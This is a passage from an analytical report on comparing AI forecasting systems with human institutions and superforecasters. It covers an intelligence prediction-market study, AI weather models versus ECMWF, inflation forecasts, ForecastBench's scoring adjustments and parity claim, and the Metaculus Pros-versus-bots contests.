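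The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome (0 or 1), compared with 0.416 for the probabilities that readers took from the reports. The traders had newer information, since they saw the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Two checks by Stastny and Lehner make it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. When readers allowed for current events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smallest, at 0.017, on questions posted more than 50 days after publication, where newer information should have helped most.

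The more serious difficulty is that the readers' numbers may not reflect what the reports say. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred from the reports differed by 50 percentage points or more. One reader might think a report implied that an event was unlikely, while another might think it implied that the same event was probable.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate ...*, argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it. The readers had just written down their own forecasts, and he doubted that they could then put these aside. He reanalysed the data using Brier scores:

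| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Internal prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' interpretation, allowing for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although each reader worked alone. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored worse when they had to say what a report implied, which Mandel attributes to the difficulty of that task. He also found correlations of 0.52 between a reader's personal forecast and interpretation of the report, and 0.98 between the readers' average scores on the two tasks.

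The 0.98 figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because it comes from five readers who answered different sets of questions. A reader with a hard set would tend to score badly on both tasks even without any bias.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, made a similar point about the 0.52. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecasts, the two lists will agree closely because summers are warmer than winters. To isolate bias, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced that reader. The average correlation was 0.26 with other readers' forecasts and 0.43 with the reader's own. Squaring these gives the share of variation in the interpretations that each accounts for, 6.8 and 18.5 per cent. The difference, about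 12 per cent of the variation, is their rough estimate of the bias.

They also replied that a report containing the words "fair chance" may have no correct numerical translation, so they had measured the report as its readers understood it. This is a sensible measure for an agency that wants to know how well it informs policymakers, if the five readers resemble policymakers. It is much less useful for testing whether an AI system has better judgement than the report's writers, because a good forecast in unclear language would score badly.

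Both sides of the dispute overlook how well someone could have done without any expertise. The calibration results in Stastny and Lehner imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. A person who answered "0 per cent" every time would have had an average error of about 0.18, much lower than the market's 0.302. This is partly because average error can reward false certainty. The Brier score does not have that defect, but it would also have been about 0.18, close to the market's 0.188. The match is approximate because Mandel's averages count a question once for every reader. Analysts write about dangers, and most dangers do not materialise in the period a question covers. An AI system that tends to say "no" could therefore appear to beat the agencies on questions drawn from their reports, so evaluators should also report the score for always answering "0 per cent".

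A forecast score also misses a report's other contributions. In 37 cases readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one they thought the report implied, and in 32 of these they became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers learned from the report's analysis of causes but rejected its conclusion. There were few such cases, but they fit what officials say they want. A more accurate probability may be of little value to an official who wanted an explanation. When Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how new forecasting programmes could become permanent, the answers of 56 per cent pointed to a lack of interest in probability estimates among analysts and decision-makers, and those of 60 per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics.

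### Weather centres

Weather centres avoid most of these problems because the forecasts they routinely produce are already numerical. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, forecasts temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities around the world several times a day. Evaluators can compare each forecast with what happened without having to interpret what the centre meant, and they can collect thousands of new results within a week.

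ECMWF's traditional forecasts come from a physical model, a program that uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, an AI model that learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It beat ECMWF's main physical forecast on most of the targets its developers tested. GenCast followed in 2024 and also beat ECMWF's ensemble on most of the targets tested. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions that shows how uncertain the forecast is.

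Each target in these tests combines a variable, a height and a lead time, such as the temperature at a certain height five days ahead. The share of targets a model wins is easy to misread because neighbouring targets are closely related. A model that forecasts temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next, so a hundred wins can reflect one strength. A tiny improvement also counts as much as a large one, and wind high in the atmosphere counts as much as wind where people live.

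The choice of score can also favour one kind of forecast. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on either of two towns, leaving the other dry. A forecaster who picks one town will be exactly right half the time and off by 20 mm in both towns the other half, so the squared error averages 200. One who predicts 10 mm in each town will always be off by 10 mm, a squared error of 100. The second forecast scores better but describes weather that cannot happen, and it might lead both towns to prepare for moderate rain instead of a possible flood. GraphCast's training penalised squared error, which encourages this kind of blurred forecast. GenCast avoids much of the blurring by producing many separate, realistic forecasts.

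An average score over ordinary days is also a poor measure of how well a model forecasts record-breaking heat, cold or wind. An AI model has no training examples of a heatwave hotter than all previous ones, whereas a physical model can apply the same equations to conditions that have never occurred. The physical model can still be wrong, because parts of it are approximations that scientists adjusted to fit past weather. Evaluators should score record events separately, because these events are too rare to affect an average much and are often the ones for which people most need a warning.

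An AI model that beat ECMWF's forecasts on every target would still not have outperformed ECMWF as an institution, because it replaces only one step in forecasting, the calculation of what happens next. GraphCast and GenCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of decades of past weather. To make a forecast, they also need an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Weather centres produce this estimate by combining readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a recent forecast from a physical model, which fills the gaps between observations.

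That step used to require a supercomputer, so an AI model that does it faster and more accurately is a major achievement. But if ECMWF and other centres stopped collecting and processing data, the model would have nothing to start from. To test whether an AI system could replace such a centre, evaluators would have to give it only the raw observations and compare its forecasts with the centre's. They would also need to ask who would maintain the training data for later systems.

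The comparison changed again in 2025, when ECMWF began running its own AI forecasting system alongside its physical model. Comparing an outside AI model with only the physical model now leaves out part of what ECMWF offers. A forecaster at a national weather service can look at both ECMWF forecasts, so a new system is worth adding only if it improves on the two together.

### Central banks and collective forecasts

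Central banks also publish numbers, but a benchmark cannot always score them as simple forecasts of what will happen. The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' projections for inflation, unemployment and growth four times a year. Each policymaker assumes that the bank will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate. If the majority chooses a different policy, the projection may turn out wrong even though the policymaker understood the economy well.

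The bank can also make its own forecasts wrong by acting on them. If its staff predict high inflation and it raises interest rates in time, inflation may stay low. A benchmark would count the prediction as an error, although it helped produce a better outcome. Intelligence warnings have the same problem when a government acts on them.

Asking an AI system to predict the Federal Reserve's next interest-rate decision is a different kind of test, because the system is scored against the bank's decision instead of competing with the bank. The natural comparisons are with economists and with the prices of financial contracts that depend on interest rates. The timing of the forecast matters because policymakers often signal their intentions beforehand. On the eve of a meeting, the system's forecast and market prices may both point to one outcome with near certainty, and a long run of correct answers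 would show little more than an ability to read those signals.

Inflation forecasts allow a more direct comparison with an institution's work. Huiyi Li of the San Francisco Fed and her collaborators compared ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation with those of a public model from the Cleveland Fed, another regional branch of the central bank. The Cleveland model produces a "nowcast", an estimate of current inflation before the official figure comes out. According to *AI can't even forecast inflation*, a post on an investment blog, ChatGPT's error was more than twice as large as the Cleveland model's up to April 2023, more than 12 times as large over the next year and more than seven times as large from May 2024.

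Leakage makes the earliest of these results especially unfavourable to ChatGPT, because it lost even though its training data covered those months. The researchers could be sure that it had not already seen the outcomes only from May 2024 onwards. The later ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because inflation was easy to forecast in that period and the Cleveland model's error was tiny. If one forecast is off by 0.02 percentage points and another by 0.14, the second error is seven times as large, but few households or investors would notice the difference. The blog's conclusion that ChatGPT is useless for economics goes much too far, particularly as the versions tested had training data that ended in 2023 or 2024. The test also did not compare ChatGPT with the judgement of the Federal Reserve's economists, since the Cleveland model is a specialised statistical tool.

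When an institution's own forecasts are hard to score, evaluators can use a prediction market or forecasting platform as the comparator, since these already give probabilities on clearly defined questions. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined how reliable such forecasts are, using about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, in 12 domains and over periods from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that events happened at roughly the rates the forecasts implied.

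This is good evidence of calibration, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Someone who says 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A better forecaster might say 0 per cent on 50 days that all stay dry and 60 per cent on the other 50, of which 30 are wet. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.12. An AI system could match a platform's calibration and still be much less able to tell which events will happen.

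Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If a platform overestimates the probability of wars and underestimates that of financial crises, its forecasts may look accurate when combined. The study found systematic overestimates and underestimates in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes. For a ministry that wants forecasts in those areas, a collective forecast is a weaker standard than the million-question average suggests, and an AI system that agrees with it may share its bias.

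## Scoring people and models on different questions: ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters answered its questions once, in July 2024. New AI systems enter every two weeks and answer new questions, so the latest systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters did. The comparison therefore depends on estimates of how difficult each group's questions were.

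### How a round works

In each round, the benchmark's software assembles 500 yes-or-no questions. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), it generates half of them, the "dataset questions", by filling templates with public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. The other half, the "market questions", come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people have already given probabilities. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

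The software finalizes the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records the market price, or the latest value of the data series, on that day. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so they cannot be in a model's training data.

For the human baseline in *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 superforecasters and randomly assigned each of them 20 questions from a list of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer additional questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and Karger and colleagues scored the median. They also recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent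 an hour on 20 questions.

In this first round, people and models answered the same 200 questions, so their Brier scores (lower is better) needed no adjustment. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude was given the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136. These results were partly provisional because Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast, which favoured anyone who agreed with the crowd.

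ForecastBench now has three leaderboards. The baseline board tests models without tools or other additions. The tournament board, which compares systems with superforecasters, lets developers use any scaffold or extra training. A system must wait 50 days after its first forecasts to appear there. Until then, it can appear on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions.

### Estimating difficulty

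A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on it.

For market questions on the tournament board, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

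Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the results of many forecasters. It assumes that

Brier score of forecaster f on question i = a(f) + g(i) + chance

where a(f) depends only on the forecaster and g(i) only on the question. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions link the two sets. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and a new system scored 0.15 on the 2026 questions. If an older model scored 0.14 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on the 2026 ones, the new questions were apparently harder by 0.06. Subtracting this gives the new system 0.09, slightly better than the superforecasters.

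This calculation goes wrong if the older model's ability changed between the two question sets. A model without access to news knows less about current events as time passes, so its scores would get worse even if the questions stayed equally hard. The later questions would then appear harder than they were, and newer systems would get too much credit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, reports that ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving out models more than a year past the end of their training data. But linking 2024 scores to 2026 scores takes several generations of models, and small errors in the same direction could add up.

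The adjustment is still much better than comparing raw scores. Dominus reports that in the institute's own simulations, forecasters' rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with their true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

### From an adjusted score to the leaderboard

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. An index of 70 does not mean the forecaster got 70 per cent of the questions right. Someone who said 51 per cent for every event that happened and 49 per cent for every event that did not would be on the right side of 50 per cent every time but score only 51.

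An adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root, so ForecastBench first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the same formula:

adjusted index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + average difficulty))

Dominus used it to reproduce the superforecasters' published result on market questions. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had outcomes. On these questions, their median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market prices, so their adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173. Adding this to 0.076935, the average difficulty of all market questions, gives 0.059635. The square root of that is about 0.244, and (1 − 0.244) × 100 is 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard.

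Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that forecasters would maximise their expected index by stating their true beliefs, as they do with the Brier score. A reader pointed out that this is false, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question the index depends on the absolute error, so someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance would do best by saying 100 per cent. This does not affect the rankings, because a lower adjusted Brier score always gives a higher index, and over hundreds of questions the incentive to exaggerate is probably tiny.

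### Why the human score fell

In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI system 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, as Good Judgment reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In August they trailed 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty. As more questions resolved, the average squared error of the market prices rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. The superforecasters' adjusted score barely changed, because their forecasts and the prices on their questions were fixed, but ForecastBench was now adding this larger average to it before taking the square root.

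| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system's adjusted score | 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Leading AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Reversing the formula gives the AI system's adjusted score for April. People performed the same in both rounds and the best AI system improved a great deal, although on the index people appear to have got much worse and the best system appears to have improved by less than a point. If August's questions had been as difficult on average as April's, August's leading system would have scored about 81.5, nearly six points above April's leading system.

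Percentages calculated from the index have the same problem. Good Judgment converted April's figures back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50 per cent larger. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would make it about 33 per cent larger. The gap between the adjusted scores is about 0.02 in both cases.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues put the date at March 2027, or May 2027 when they changed only the scale and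 fitted the straight line to the Brier Index.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, earlier than any of these estimates. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce a final probability. It was also the first publicly identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because they often call for judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened.

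The institute tested whether each system differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, so none of these differences was close to statistically significant. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41 per cent of the time.

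They do not show equality either, because the announcement gives no margin within which the institute would count two forecasters as equal, and the human sample is too small to support a narrow one. On market questions, Dominus gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' adjusted score. At August's average difficulty, that corresponds to an index between about 72.6 and 79.6, a range of seven points, compared with Cassi's lead of one point. Having AI systems answer thousands more questions will not narrow that range, because it comes from the 57 questions that people answered.

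The institute listed most of these weaknesses in its announcement. It warned that the statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the data fit parity better than an AI lead. The Hindustan Times later repeated the institute's claim in September, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

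### Good Judgment's objections

In its July 2026 reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputed the claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the "Superforecaster" trademark, so it has a commercial reason to stress what AI cannot do. It is also building its own AI forecasting tools, according to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The benchmark's data and design support some of its objections better than others.

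Good Judgment's main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The superforecasters' margin over the market on those questions is fixed, but the market may have changed. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because traders now use AI, a system has to be better than the 2024 superforecasters to beat the market by the same margin, and the old baseline would favour people. However, superforecasters can also use AI now, so the baseline may understate how well they would do today. Nobody can tell from the existing data which effect is larger.

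The two sides' market questions might also differ in a way that the adjustment misses. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is near 50 per cent than when it is near 0 or 100. A sample with many uncertain questions could therefore make the people who answered it look better than they are. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the whole pool, and their margin over the market hardly changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This suggests that their margin did not come from answering more uncertain questions, though the two sides' questions could still differ in subject matter.

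Another way to get shared questions is to give a new system the ones people have already forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with the benchmark's July 2024 questions and found its system statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Reusing questions avoids differences in difficulty, but many of the outcomes were public by 2025 and could have leaked to the system.

Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters read one another's reasoning and communicate for roughly the second half of the nine days, so Good Judgment's further objection, that they did not work in teams, is only partly right. But they did not have an established team or months in which to update their forecasts, and Good Judgment says that even its basic service uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice the benchmark's average. Under the averaging formula used earlier for groups, going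 from 8 to 16 people reduces the error variance by about 11 per cent if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and by about 4 per cent if it is 0.6. The larger panel would probably have done a little better, and a team with time to update might have done better still. The 2024 median is therefore a weak proxy for the service Good Judgment's customers buy.

The objection about disclosed question types is stronger. Developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can build systems specifically for them, while the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. This is legitimate, since the answers still lie in the future and a good tool for predicting exchange rates is useful. But success on familiar templates is weaker evidence of how a system would handle a new kind of question. The institute plans to update the dataset questions, and a sharp drop in AI scores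 on the new ones would suggest that developers had fitted their systems to the old ones.

Market questions are less vulnerable to this, though Good Judgment notes that some resemble dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which few decision-makers would commission a panel of superforecasters to answer.

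In April Good Judgment also dismissed AI leads on the preliminary board as noise. Four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters in March, and three of them fell below as more questions resolved. The criticism was fair then, but it fits July's results less well. By then 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters' performance on dataset questions on the tournament board, where entrants wait 50 days.

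With so many entrants, some will still rank too high by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys, who expected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The survey was published in February 2026. The median superforecaster in it expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

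*Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that people keep an advantage. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on such decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance while the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the Brier scores for forecasts of 100 and 92 per cent differ by only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve also makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, too few to establish a small advantage.

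### What the market price is worth

On the tournament board, models receive the market price in their instructions, so they can easily score well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models had apparently done so. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

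Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying every price. Copying the price from the due date would give an adjusted score of exactly zero, because that price also defines the difficulty, and an index of 72.3 at August's average difficulty of 0.076935. The price in the instructions is ten days older and less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767. Copying it adds about 0.0076 to the adjusted score and lowers the index to 70.9. On this scale, the superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than a copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher.

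On market questions, a program that just repeats the number in its instructions would score above 70 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 scored no higher than such a program.

The institute tests how much its own models depend on the price by running them on the same questions with and without it. Across 30 such pairs of runs, seeing the price improved the index by a median of 15.7 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged scores 70.9, so on balance the models made their forecasts worse when they departed from it. These models lacked the search tools of the tournament's leading systems, and nobody has measured in the same way how much those systems depend on the price.

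*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes an earlier version of Cassi that made its own forecast and then compared it with the market price. If the two differed significantly, a language model could review and change the forecast. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. A system like this does more than copy the market price, but its benchmark score may overstate how well it would forecast questions that no market covers.

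Close agreement with the market does not prove copying. About half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, and competent forecasters working independently will give similar answers about a near-impossible event. Dominus points out that outside developers do not publish their instructions, so a system whose forecasts resemble the market's may have used the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached the same view independently.

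The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 market questions in their set, and some of their written explanations mention it. One described a market price of 36 per cent as about right. The comparison with Cassi is therefore fair in this respect, though neither result is a pure measure of unaided judgement. It shows how much each could improve on the market's existing forecast.

### Who beats the market

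Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market, using resampling to estimate the uncertainty. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5 per cent. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

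Without the correction, two entries came out ahead: Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because others had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers chose as the standard in 2024. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard. That leaderboard used largely the same results that Dominus then tested, so the test probably exaggerates the system's advantage.

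The calculations agree with the institute's published method on the main points. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions, that the two halves of the benchmark have equal weight, and that tournament models receive a price from about ten days before the deadline. The formula also reproduces the published index.

Dominus's headline, that 442 forecasters did worse than the price "they were handed", does not quite match the test behind it. The test used adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, ten days after the one in the instructions. The later price is a stricter standard. Against the older price, the margins of Cassi's system and the superforecasters would probably be about 0.008 larger, and one or both might be significant after the correction, but Dominus reports no significance test against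 that price. The later price is still a sensible standard for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up.

The result is also weaker evidence about the latest AI systems than "442 of 527" suggests. Many entries are old models, or the same model with different instructions, so their failures are not 442 separate pieces of evidence. An entry with a small real advantage over the market could also easily miss statistical significance after correction for 527 tests.

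*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, tests whether forecasts contain useful information that the market price lacks. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together, and measures the improvement in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding a model's forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 nats per question, roughly equivalent to raising that probability from 70 to 70.1 per cent. In the July 2024 round, adding a superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09 nats, roughly equivalent to a rise from 70 to 77 per cent.

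The models' contribution did not grow over the two years, even though newer models were much more capable in other ways. The contrast with the superforecasters is striking, but the human figure comes from one round and 23 people, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Systems from outside developers did somewhat better than the standard models, though Vaticinus Research itself calls this difference fragile. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary models add much to a market, but it does little to rule out that a specialised system such as Cassi's does.

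### A new human sample

The Forecasting Research Institute announced that it would collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. As of early December, it appeared not to have published any results. Hatch has called for people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. Metaculus already does this with its Pros and bots.

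A new round in which people and models answer the same questions would remove the need to estimate difficulty across two years. It would also test the institute's method so far, because the leaderboard already implies a gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If a direct comparison on several hundred questions produced a very different gap, the most likely explanations would be a faulty adjustment, an unlucky sample in 2024, or a real change in how well superforecasters perform now that they have AI to help them. To distinguish a real change from the other two explanations, the institute would have to record which superforecasters used AI, and ideally ask some of them not to.

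## Team against team: Metaculus professionals and forecasting bots

Metaculus gives its Pros and its bots the same questions in the same weeks, so neither side can gain from easier questions. ForecastBench, by contrast, has to estimate how difficult each side's questions were. The Metaculus bots are programs that research a question with language models and submit a forecast without a person's help. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten Pros and a team of ten bots finished almost level.

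### How Metaculus set up the contest

Between January and April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions that counted towards the results, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked at random from each week's list. Sixty-three of the 99 had yes-or-no answers, 27 had numerical answers and 9 were multiple choice.

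Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros did not answer, and the top ten became the bot team. Luck on the questions both groups answered therefore could not affect the selection. This method excluded two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, that ranked in the top ten across all 297 questions.

The selection probably still favoured the bots slightly. Metaculus chose the ten bots after the season ended, using questions from the same months as the contest, so nobody could have picked that team in January. It had selected the Pros beforehand for their past results, and also for explaining their reasoning clearly, which doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate.

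The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period. The extra time favours the Pros, though less than it might seem, because a bot can read a lot in 90 minutes. Questions closed at all hours, and only the forecasts standing at closing counted. This favours the bots, which could use the latest news while a Pro was asleep.

The Pros could also see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which the bots could not. This favours the Pros if they share facts and correct mistakes, but discussion can also spread a mistake through the team. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which could otherwise have matched the Pros by copying them.

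Metaculus combined each team's forecasts into one by taking the median for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and averaging the members' probability distributions for numeric ones. Metaculus used the same method for both teams, but the median may have helped the bots more, because it limits the effect of one wild answer. Several bot makers said their programs had occasionally misread a question's terms, with disastrous results. If a member missed a question, Metaculus combined the others' forecasts, so one bot's failure had little effect on its team's forecast.

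Numeric questions raised two more fairness problems. First, the platform rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots weren't penalized for their very worst answers. The website also stops people from entering such forecasts. Second, some bot makers had inflated their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers, for example on a question about aircraft deliveries. People have to draw their distributions by hand on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus found such questions, it changed their format to remove the advantage.

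### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score is positive if the bots did better, negative if the Pros did better, and zero if they did equally well. For numeric questions, the formula uses the height of each team's probability curve at the true value instead of the probability.

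Suppose the bots give an event a 60 per cent chance and the Pros give it 80 per cent. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −28.8. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 69.3, using the probabilities that each team gave to the event not happening. If the Pros were right that the chance was 80 per cent, the bots would lose about 9 points on average.

The head-to-head score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, forecasters maximise their expected log score by stating what they believe. The Brier score has the same property, but the log score penalises confident mistakes far more heavily. When the bots say 99.9 per cent and the Pros say 99 per cent, the bots gain 0.9 points if the event happens and lose 230 if it doesn't. One such mistake in 99 questions would lower the bots' average by 2.3 points,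 which is more than the gap between the teams in spring.

### Six contests

Metaculus has now published six comparisons of this kind. The scores are averages per question, from the bot team's side.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
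| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

If the Pros always gave the actual outcome a probability of 80 per cent, bots would score −20.0 by giving it about 65 per cent and −1.25 by giving it 79 per cent.

Language models improved a great deal over the year of the first four contests, but the intervals around the bots' scores are too wide to show whether the bots were catching up or falling behind. As Wilson points out, the true score could have been about −15 in all four.

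The improvement of 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, much too large to be due to chance. The standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, estimated from the intervals, also fell from about 42 points to about 18, so the two teams' forecasts had probably become much more alike.

Better scaffolds seem to have contributed to this improvement. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, give a language model the same prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of them ranked second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The near-draw between the teams therefore reflects the performance of complete forecasting systems, and a language model with a simple prompt would probably have done worse.

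In spring the bots lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and won by 3.5 on numeric ones. There were only nine multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, so these differences could easily be luck.

The Pros also did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the spring questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would occur only about one time in a hundred. Wilson still found no significant difference between the teams, because the bots' wins tended to be larger than the Pros'.

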